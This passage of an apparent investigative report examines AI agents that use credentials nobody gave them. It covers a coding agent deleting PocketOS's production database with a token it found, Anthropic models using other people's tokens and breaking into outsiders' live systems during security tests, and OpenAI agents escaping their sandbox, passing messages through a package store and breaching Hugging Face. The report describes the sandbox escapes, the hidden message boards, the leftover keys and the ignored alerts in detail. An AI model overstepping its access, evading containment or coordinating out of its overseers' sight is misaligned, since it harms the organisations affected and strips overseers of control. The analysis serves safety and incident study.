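To do that, it needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single request to Railway's application programming interface (API), which programs use to give Railway instructions. The token was valid, so Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held PocketOS's production data, the live records its customers depended on. Neither Crane nor Railway explains how a request made during a staging task came to specify a production volume.

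Within ten minutes, Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". The volume's backups were also gone, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental desks to collect their cars, and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest rental firms were missing from the restored database, although the payment processor was still billing them.

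In *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, Farrant (2026) describes an outage of more than 30 hours. The figure probably comes from Crane's post, where he wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. By then PocketOS was running again on the old backup, so the service may have been completely down for less than 30 hours, but the records were missing for longer.

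Railway told ABC News that it eventually recovered the deleted data from off-site disaster backups, according to Hoodline (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message announcing the recovery, dated Monday 27 April. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives the recovery time as two days, though the dates suggest closer to three.

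### A token for web addresses

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach its services, but the token also allowed every other action in Railway's API. Crane writes that nobody at PocketOS knew this, that Railway's page for creating tokens gave no warning, and that the company would never have stored the token if it had known.

Crane claims that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it gives unlimited control. Abdelwahab replies that PocketOS had used an account token, the broadest kind, and that a suitable narrower token existed. He concedes that Railway's process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

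Crane was wrong that nobody could limit a token to one environment. Railway's *Public API* documentation says customers can create tokens in the dashboard for a whole account, one workspace, or one environment within a project. But none of these tokens limits what its holder can do within that scope. *Empty Pockets*, a critique of Crane's post in The Daily WTF, describes creating a token and finding that even the narrowest kind allows any action within its environment.

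If the token had covered only staging, the agent could not have deleted the production volume. But PocketOS wanted the token for its services' web addresses, and changing those in production requires a token that works in production. Even Railway's narrowest token for that job could have deleted the production data. A token that could only change web addresses would have prevented the deletion, but Railway's dashboard did not offer one. One customer asked for read-only tokens, for peace of mind when using AI agents, in mariocodesforfun's thread *API token read only access* on Railway's support forum.

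Abdelwahab calls the token "long-lived", but neither side gives its age or says clearly whether PocketOS still needed it, so it may not have been stale. A token used every week to manage domains would have been just as dangerous in that file, and an expiry date would have helped only if it had fallen before 24 April. PocketOS knew what the token was for but had no accurate record of what it could access.

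### Forty-eight hours or none

When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before removing the data, and the customer could undo the deletion during that time. When a program deleted a volume through the API, Railway removed the data immediately.

Abdelwahab calls the API route "legacy". Customers' deployment scripts had long relied on Railway to carry out any authenticated request immediately. But Railway still documented the route, whereas Colonial had forgotten its VPN profile. Ten days before the incident, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* listed the deletion request among its examples, with a warning that it would permanently delete the volume and all its data.

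Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. So Railway's staff knew about the gap, but the company closed it only after the PocketOS deletion. In an earlier post promoting the window, Abdelwahab had argued that when people delete production systems by accident, their tools are to blame, not their skill.

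If the API had imposed the same 48-hour delay, the agent's request would still have succeeded and the booking system might still have gone down. But Crane knew about the deletion within minutes and could have cancelled it that afternoon. The delay helps only if somebody notices in time. Rental firms notice quickly when their bookings vanish, but if one department uses a database only at the end of each month, the 48 hours could pass over a weekend before anyone noticed it was missing.

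Crane wants to go further and require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as approval by text message or email. The Daily WTF is sceptical because most cloud providers' APIs have no such step and treat any request with the right credentials as intentional. Confirmation would probably have prevented this deletion, but it would also have blocked every script that deletes test storage overnight. A delay is more practical because those scripts can run unchanged.

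### The backups

Railway let customers schedule backups of a volume, but deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Crane writes that Railway stored the backups inside the volume. The Daily WTF doubts that this is literally true, and Abdelwahab writes instead that deleting the volume set off a second deletion that made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another site, but PocketOS could reach neither set on Saturday morning.

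Railway had disclosed in its documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, in a line that Crane calls "buried". Months before the incident, a Railway customer, tlonny, raised the problem on the company's forum in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. tlonny often wiped test volumes, feared wiping a production volume by accident, and asked how to protect the backups. Another user replied that it seemed impossible.

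If PocketOS had kept a nightly copy with another provider, the deletion would still have happened, but the company would have lost at most a day of bookings and the time needed to restore the copy. The rental desks would have had nearly all their records on Saturday. The Daily WTF infers from the three-month-old backup that PocketOS had once made separate copies and then stopped. That is plausible, but Crane doesn't explain where the old backup came from.

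Railway eventually recovered the data from its disaster backups. But for more than a day it could not tell PocketOS whether that would be possible, so PocketOS had to plan as if the records were gone. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, Railway's later guide for users of a common database program, advises customers to practise a restore and note how long it took and how old the copy was.

### Whose failure

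Crane blames the incident on Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. He thinks Railway's part was arguably worse than Cursor's, because the weaknesses affected every customer with production data there. He doesn't include his own company, but The Daily WTF faults it for leaving a powerful token where an agent could find it, relying on one provider for both the data and the backups, and not reading the documentation for either.

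Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that when other critics suggested PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". The complaint is fair, since the agent had no instruction to look for tokens or delete anything, but it is a poor defence of the set-up. The agent could read the file containing the token, and a valid token works for whoever holds it.

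PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a recent copy of its data elsewhere. Only Railway could have delayed deletions made through the API or offered a token limited to managing domains. Crane's complaint about Railway is therefore stronger than his critics acknowledge, even though his company could have prevented most of the damage without Railway's help.

### The agent's "confession"

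After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing", and many news reports led with it.

The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model answers a question by continuing the text of the session, which by then contained the safety rules, the record of the deletion and a question from an angry user. An apology that lists the broken rules is a likely continuation of that text, whatever led to the deletion. The Daily WTF makes the same argument. It is based on how the models work, not on an experiment, but it is enough reason not to treat the reply as a reliable account of why the agent acted.

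Parts of the reply are still useful because the session log would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. The claim that the agent "guessed" the deletion would stay within staging is much harder to confirm. The agent may have guessed wrong about which data it was deleting, or it may have made no estimate of the effect at all and offered the guess as a plausible excuse.

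A better test would repeat the task many times in a harmless copy of the system, changing one detail at a time, such as whether the volume's name included the word "production". Neither Crane nor Railway reports doing this. Abdelwahab suggests that an agent works from an interpretation of its task and that this interpretation can drift. Many other explanations would also fit the facts.

### Why the written rules did not stop it

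PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules for the project, and Cursor adds its own instructions. Crane writes that both safeguards failed at once. Both were text that the model received with its task. Such text can make an action less likely, but it cannot block a request to Railway, because Railway's server never receives the text.

The wording was also narrower than the news reports suggest. The rule quoted in the agent's reply banned destructive or irreversible commands in git, the program developers use to track changes to their code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting storage at a hosting company is not a git command. The agent still classed the deletion as a breach, describing it as "far worse" than the examples in the rule. A sensible person would read the rule that way too, but a list of forbidden commands will always leave some out. Another rule, against guessing, was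 broad enough to cover the case, but it could work only if the model detected that it was guessing.

Crane lists earlier failures of Cursor's safeguards. In December 2025 a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Crane concludes that vendors must enforce limits in the API and the token system rather than "in a paragraph of text the model is supposed to read and obey".

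Cursor can also ask for human approval before an agent acts. According to The Daily WTF, it asks before every action through another company's tools unless the user has exempted the tool. The site assumes that PocketOS had turned such protections off, but Crane's post does not include the approval settings. The rule may not have applied anyway, because the agent sent its request from the command line instead of through Railway's own tool for agents. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

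### An accident without an intruder

PocketOS's agent had a legitimate task, no attacker steered it, and nobody at the company considered the token dangerous. The deletion was what Qu and colleagues call an overeager action, and it did far more damage than anything in their staged tests. Anthropic has also reported agents using credentials that nobody had given them.

Finding the token took no special skill. A developer searching the same files would have found it too, though one with a login problem in staging would have had less reason to look. The agent differed more clearly in using the token to delete storage without asking. Most developers would have asked a colleague before using an unfamiliar token that way.

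Abdelwahab argues that people know the difference between production and staging even when an API treats them alike. They usually do, but they sometimes make the same kind of mistake as the agent. Two weeks after the PocketOS deletion, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss*, a post on Railway's forum, that they had accidentally replaced a production database volume and lost everything on it. The agent made a destructive step more likely, but Railway's immediate deletion was dangerous for people too.

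### What Railway changed

On 1 May, Railway announced in its *Changelog #0288* that it now waits 48 hours before carrying out volume deletions requested through the API, so that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" cannot destroy data with one request. It also delayed the deletion of the volume's backups, and Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers choose a token. According to Hoodline, Railway was also helping PocketOS tighten its set-up.

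The delay can make a successful deletion look like a failure. In August a customer saw that deleted volumes still appeared in the list and reported that the deletions were failing. meirelon later acknowledged in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the deletions had worked and the volumes were in their 48-hour wait. Railway had emailed a link for cancelling the deletion, but the customer had kept repeating the command. An agent could misread the list in the same way and look for a more forceful method.

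One such method may still exist. A customer can wipe a volume, which empties it without deleting it. In its reply to muckenhammer-create, Railway offered the 48-hour recovery only for deleted volumes. In early December 2026, Railway's *Backups* page still had the warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

Railway's dashboard tokens are also still not restricted by type of action. Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat a workspace token like administrator access and to share it only with people they would make administrators. This advice is clearer than anything Crane remembers seeing when he created his token, but it does not reduce what the token can do.

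Railway recommends that agents use its own connection service, which it had promoted on X the day before the deletion. Users sign in through a browser, choose which projects the agent can reach, and leave no token on the computer. Crane objected that the service used the same permission system as the token his agent had found. Abdelwahab writes that the service's fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That may be true of an agent that uses only those tools, but PocketOS's agent called the API directly with a token from a file, and installing the service would not have removed that token.

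## Anthropic's reports of agents using credentials they were not given

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database ran on Claude Opus 4.6. More than two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model had given examples of it using tokens that nobody had given it. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, covering its abilities and safety test results. In July 2026 Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' live systems during security tests. Anthropic has the full session logs and can rerun them with details changed, so its reports can explain more about why agents do this than the PocketOS accounts can, although Anthropic decides which cases to publish.

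### A GitHub token and a Slack token

Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its staff used the model for their own work and reported hundreds of observations about its behaviour. Two of the published examples involve tokens.

In one case, a user asked the model to make a GitHub pull request (a proposal to change shared code). The model was not logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched for another way, found a personal access token that someone had misplaced on an internal system, and used it. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to a different user.

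In the other, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do so. It found a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, on the computer where it was running. It used the token to question a bot in a public channel from its user's account. Staff had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, and Anthropic does not report whether the model recognised the token as off limits.

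Anthropic reports no damage from either case. The GitHub case is the clearer breach, because the model used another person's identity when it could have asked for help. The Slack token belonged to the user the model was working for, although that user had not asked it to post in public.

Anthropic also had an older model check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in Claude Code during internal use. It found "occasional" further cases where Opus 4.6 aggressively acquired tokens or used overly broad permissions when narrower ones failed. The wholesaler's administrator did much the same when the payment script failed its first test.

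The results of the planned tests were mixed. In more than 100 coding scenarios, Opus 4.6 was more cautious than its predecessor about risky actions, including deleting data volumes, the action it took at PocketOS eleven weeks later. A better average than an older model's is weak evidence about any one session. In another test, Anthropic gave models impossible tasks in on-screen programs and made an obviously unwanted shortcut available, such as credentials that would get past a login. Opus 4.6 took these shortcuts slightly less often than its predecessor, but it improvised other workarounds more often, even when its instructions discouraged them. For example, when told to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote one and sent it.

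### Credentials withheld on purpose

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it offered only to vetted partners, Anthropic reports that earlier versions searched in unintended ways for credentials, some of which it had deliberately withheld. In several cases they obtained credentials for messaging services, source code repositories or Anthropic's own API. Occasionally the model tried to get around an obstacle after the software running it had warned it not to.

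Anthropic judged even these earlier versions less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. It did not see equally severe behaviour in the final version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. Even so, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview probably posed more risk than any model it had released before. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. Staff give a reliable model more access and check on it less, so its rare mistakes can do more harm.

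### Live systems in a security test

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to live systems at three organisations. In a follow-up analysis, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

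All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look.

| Model | How it came to attack outsiders | Credentials involved | How it ended |
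|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, tried to give up, and found that the exit command did not work | A password in a file on an outsider's machine gave it administrator access | It used up its processing budget |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | It took credentials and several hundred rows of live data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
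| Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it | A security firm's scanner leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It used passwords and tokens, including some that a company had left exposed | It recognised a real company and stopped |

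Anthropic says the agents broke in using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and systems that required no login, and it found no use of complex vulnerabilities. The password file in the January incident closely resembles the settings file beside the wholesaler's script. But Anthropic does not say how old any of these credentials were or whether anyone still needed them. The security firm's scanner was in daily use, so its credentials were probably not stale. The incidents show that agents can find and use badly protected credentials on systems they have never seen, but not that those credentials were forgotten. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

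### Bad judgement or missing instructions

In these cases, the model may have misjudged what it was authorised to do, or it may never have been given that information. Anthropic leaned towards the second explanation in July, when it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. After further work, it put more weight on the models' judgement, blaming "biased reasoning" (reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

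Anthropic studied the Opus 4.7 incident by restarting the recorded session at chosen points, changing one detail and observing what the model did next. With nothing changed, the model acted against the real company's system in about 69% of reruns. The rate was almost the same (67%) when Anthropic added a record showing that the company was a genuine, long-established business. It fell to 23% when Anthropic added a notice from the company's system that access was not permitted, and nearly all of the remaining actions were read-only. It fell to zero when Anthropic added a message from the operator prohibiting access.

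A clear statement about permission had much more effect than further proof that the company was real, which Opus 4.7 had already recognised. This supports the view that the environment was at fault. However, the model's written reasoning mentioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack and whether that covered a live company, it always answered that it had no such permission. Pointed questions can push a model towards the expected answer, and Anthropic warns that wording affected the replies. Even so, the model seems to have had enough information to doubt its authority, but rarely considered the question unprompted.

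Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse because it often went past a limit it had been given. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. The reruns began partway through a session already full of misconduct, so the model may partly have been continuing an established pattern. Long office tasks also build up a history, though, and a rule given at the start of one may become less effective in the same way.

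Some of the attacks might not have happened if the models had been able to stop. Anthropic reran the internal research model's session with a command that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times.

The office cases divide in a similar way. Bad judgement better explains the use of the GitHub token, which the model was aware belonged to someone else. Missing instructions could explain the use of the Slack token, given the broad permissions and the fact that the account was the user's own.

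A similar experiment with ordinary office work would separate the explanations better. Researchers could give an agent a task it cannot finish with its own access, leave a working token where the agent can find it, and vary one detail at a time, such as labelling the token with its owner and purpose, adding a rule against using it, or providing a working way to request access. The main problem would be missing information if the agent left labelled tokens alone, or poor judgement if it used them anyway.

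Researchers could also show the token to a fresh copy of the model with no task to finish, and ask whether it would be allowed to use the token. If the copy answered no but the working agent used the token anyway, that would suggest the task was distorting the agent's judgement. Anthropic used this method to study a different question, whether outputs came from real systems. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79% of the outputs from its session did, but the model clearly said so for only 1% of them while it was working. Researchers should also give human engineers the same office tasks, since some of them would borrow a colleague's token too.

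On present evidence, missing limits and the lack of a working way to stop explain much of how the security-test incidents began, and the model's poor judgement explains why most continued. An organisation can set clear limits and provide a way to stop, but it still has to keep tokens out of reach because it cannot retrain the model.

### Whether the behaviour has become rarer

Most of Anthropic's published percentages do not measure how often agents use credentials they find. These include a rate below one in a million coding transcripts in the Mythos Preview card and a rate below 0.01% in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The closest comparison across models comes from two sets of simulated tests in the follow-up analysis.

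| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in a security exercise | Runs with an attempt to break out of the test environment during other technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to break out became much rarer, but severely harmful actions, which include faking an identity and breaking into an outsider's system, did not. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both did worse on this measure than Opus 4.6. Anthropic stresses how much better they did than Mythos 5, which was an outlier. The tests also used an automated tester designed to provoke misconduct, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, and nobody knows how often such situations arise in ordinary work.

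Anthropic's general risk ratings, by contrast, rose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and the company later admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misconduct this severe. On 24 July, the day Anthropic identified the first three incidents, it published its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which reported "no new concerning alignment properties". For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. It also found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Such an agent might believe an old note inviting anyone on the team to use a password.

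The newest models are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with keeping the risk rating at "low". That rating is for overall danger, so it could stay the same even if the use of found credentials became more or less common.

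Tests are also getting harder to interpret. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better, but it could also behave worse. In the simulated security exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after stating that the environment was fake.

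The examples from everyday work are less well quantified. They come from internal use at Anthropic, where staff used unreleased versions and sometimes gave them unusually broad access. Anthropic chose which examples to publish and does not report how many sessions involved a model that was blocked and had a usable credential within reach. Without that total, "occasional" could mean that agents rarely take such credentials or that they rarely come across them.

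Six of the 141,006 security test runs, or about one in 23,500, led to the three incidents in the July disclosure. The total is not the right denominator, because many of the other runs may never have combined a blocked task with an outside system the agent could reach. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as severe. That search started from signs of internet access and relied on Claude to review the flagged transcripts, so it does not measure how often agents borrow tokens inside a company.

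Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, assesses how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's reporting is, but Simula did not test the models. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has an agreement to investigate the four security-test incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff. It does not include a separate investigation of the GitHub and Slack cases.

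## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: agents gather exposed credentials

The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's review involved far more agents than anything the review found. Between 8 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment, collected credentials that other people had left exposed, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack the company. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 production workers, the server processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's users.

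Three accounts cover most of what the public knows. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published a long technical report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two METR staff wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The accounts agree on the main events but differ on some numbers and on what the agents were looking for.

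### The package store

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in isolated environments, often with little or no internet access. The agents still need software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal package store using Artifactory. Many workloads used the same login for it. Any agent with that login could write to the store, and any other could read what it had written.

On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using Google Drive files that it could not reach, though OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package store, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later another agent lacked a protein database file and reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, so it left a note in the store asking for a copy. Other agents began finding such notes on 13 May and added their own. The shared login let the agents do all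 of this without any software flaw.

Also on 13 May, an agent with internet access needed the same protein file. It guessed that the file came from Hugging Face and searched there using a Hugging Face user's token that was already public. On 26 May, agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create new material on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion. By 26 May, other agents had also found a flaw in the package store that gave them internet access.

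On 26 June, agents gained control of the store itself. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. The store's old service for renewing credentials had a flaw nobody knew about. The agents combined this flaw with the shared login to obtain a credential with administrator rights. They kept that access until late on 4 July, when their heavy use of the store made it unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the notes, and removed the shared login from new workloads. It resumed testing on 7 July.

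### Six days in July

Agents were posting messages again within about a day. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and on 8 July some discovered that they could create folders in the rebuilt store and write messages in the folder names. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 more. By 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files, according to METR.

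Removing the shared login had not prevented this, because an agent could create a folder with only the minimal access needed to install software. Erasing the notes may not have removed everything the agents had learned from them. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and part of that training took place while the first board was open.

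Agents first reached the public internet on 8 July, through another flaw in the package store. On 9 July they took over a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put online without a login, which gave them a base outside OpenAI's network. The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. OpenAI says all 14 were valid and could be used to make changes, whereas METR mentions two working credentials, and neither explains the difference.

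On 11 July agents uploaded datasets that exploited weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed them. The agents first obtained some of the company's internal credentials, and that afternoon they ran code on its workers. Around midnight they reached a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of servers run as one system. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

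The agents downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Most of those actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reports, and the agents sent every destructive request to Hugging Face's cloud services as a simulation, whereas the PocketOS agent deleted a volume without simulating the request first.

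Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Open doors and new flaws

Some steps in the attack relied on access that people had left in place. Some of the main examples fit the idea of forgotten automation better than others.

| What people had left in place | What the agents gained | Was it forgotten? |
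|---|---|---|
| One package-store login shared by many workloads | A way to exchange notes in May and a starting point for administrator access in June | No, OpenAI had designed it that way and agents used it daily |
| An old credential-refresh service in the package store | Administrator access to the store | Possibly, but the agents also needed an unknown flaw in it |
| A customer's test application on Modal, open without a login | A base outside OpenAI's network | Unclear, and the agents also had to exploit the application |
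| 14 user credentials in a public dataset | The ability to act as Hugging Face users | Probably overlooked, though nobody has published their age |
| An internal Hugging Face credential that worked across clusters | Administrator access beyond the first workers | Apparently not, since it belonged to the company's access-management tool |

The Modal application is the simplest of these. Modal's technology chief told Reuters that the customer's endpoint had allowed "anyone on the internet" to run code there (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the attack had not compromised Modal's own platform.

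Other steps required previously unknown software flaws, which agents used to escape OpenAI's test environment, gain administrator rights over the package store and run code at Hugging Face. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the store's later release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face traced the break-in to two weaknesses in its dataset processing and did not mention the exposed user credentials.

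The July attack is therefore limited evidence about forgotten automation. Only the refresh service and the user credentials look much like things someone forgot to remove, and the agents could not have used the refresh service without a new flaw. Agents that find unknown vulnerabilities could still have breached an organisation with a perfect record of its old accounts.

The exposed credentials still mattered. According to METR, agents tried to open their own Hugging Face accounts, and OpenAI had seen no sign that any succeeded. A human attacker could probably have registered in a few minutes, so the leaked credentials may have been more useful to the agents than to a person. Cancelling those 14 credentials would have removed one source, though the agents in May had found others.

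The token use on 13 May is clearer evidence, even though it did far less damage. The agent had permission to use the internet and was stuck on an ordinary research task. It didn't need to exploit a flaw because somebody had exposed a token and not cancelled it. Many companies now give agents web access and tasks that may turn out to be impossible.

The incident supports Goel's point about excessive privilege more strongly. OpenAI gave many separate workloads one login, and at Hugging Face a compromised worker could obtain a credential that made about 54 destinations reachable. These credentials were dangerous regardless of their age. Narrower access would have reduced what the agents could do after exploiting the unknown flaws, though it would not have removed the flaws.

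A person could also have found the 14 credentials, since they were in a public dataset, but the agents could try more. Fortune quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that language-model agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. A finding that one agent posted on the board also reached hundreds of others immediately.

### What the agents left behind

By 13 July, agents had copied the key that the package store used to sign its credentials. They left key material in the store's cache, along with the means to decrypt it and working code for making new credentials. Anyone who could reach that part of the cache could read all of this without logging in.

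Six days later, agents running on a different unreleased model found these files during a separate test. They made a new administrator credential, which the store accepted, and then gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. Agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets management service that day. OpenAI treats this as separate from the Hugging Face attack because none of it contributed to the break-in there.

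The wholesaler's payment script took years to become undocumented, orphaned and unused with a working password, but the copied key reached the same state in less than a week. OpenAI had no record of the copy, the agents that made it had finished, and the key still worked because nobody had replaced it. The code left by the earlier agents showed exactly what the key was for.

This can happen whenever an agent can write to storage that outlasts its task. Agents save notes, keys and programs to help themselves or one another. When a run ends, its files remain, and nobody knows to look for them because no person asked for them. A later agent may come across them while searching for something else. If it has a similar task, the files are more useful to it than to an employee who found them.

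The copied key was one of many such leftovers. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On 9 July, agents had obtained access tokens valid for a year, although the agents' runs lasted only days. They had also put a substitute program in the store's cache under a trusted name. A later test could have loaded and run it, but OpenAI found no sign that any did.

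The agents had also stored files outside OpenAI's network, in a stranger's account on another company's service, and OpenAI had to arrange for the files to be removed. METR also noticed that a later group of agents had rediscovered the message board after 13 July and adopted a method the first group had devised for signing messages. METR could not follow this up because those dates were outside its agreed scope.

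### Alerts before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package store both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

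A second alert followed on 5 July, after the store had gone down. This time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that someone had taken control of the store, and they took it offline that day. But OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Testing restarted two days later, before anyone had addressed why agents were looking for a way out.

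Nobody at Knight acted on the 97 warning emails. OpenAI's staff investigated the alerts and correctly identified the source of the activity, but still let the tests continue. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The scan of 27 June was less obvious at the time than it looks now, but OpenAI had found an unauthorised administrator account before it restarted the tests, which was serious even without hindsight.

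Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorted its security alerts. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, when it still did not know which model had carried out the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

A third alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, concerned unusual activity by accounts linked to the package store. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, three minutes after agents had solved the challenge in one of them. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already cancelled two of the credentials. From that contact, the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

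OpenAI has since expanded a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It believes the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but the team had already received two alerts and the tests had continued. It may matter more that OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers a severe alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

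### Tasks that no model could solve

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved in OpenAI's many attempts. Those 198 are 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Some of the unsolved tasks may be possible. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked through the specified weakness, which is more than the share OpenAI found unsolved. Models may have reached some correct answers in ways its creators did not intend, which could explain the difference, but neither report reconciles the figures.

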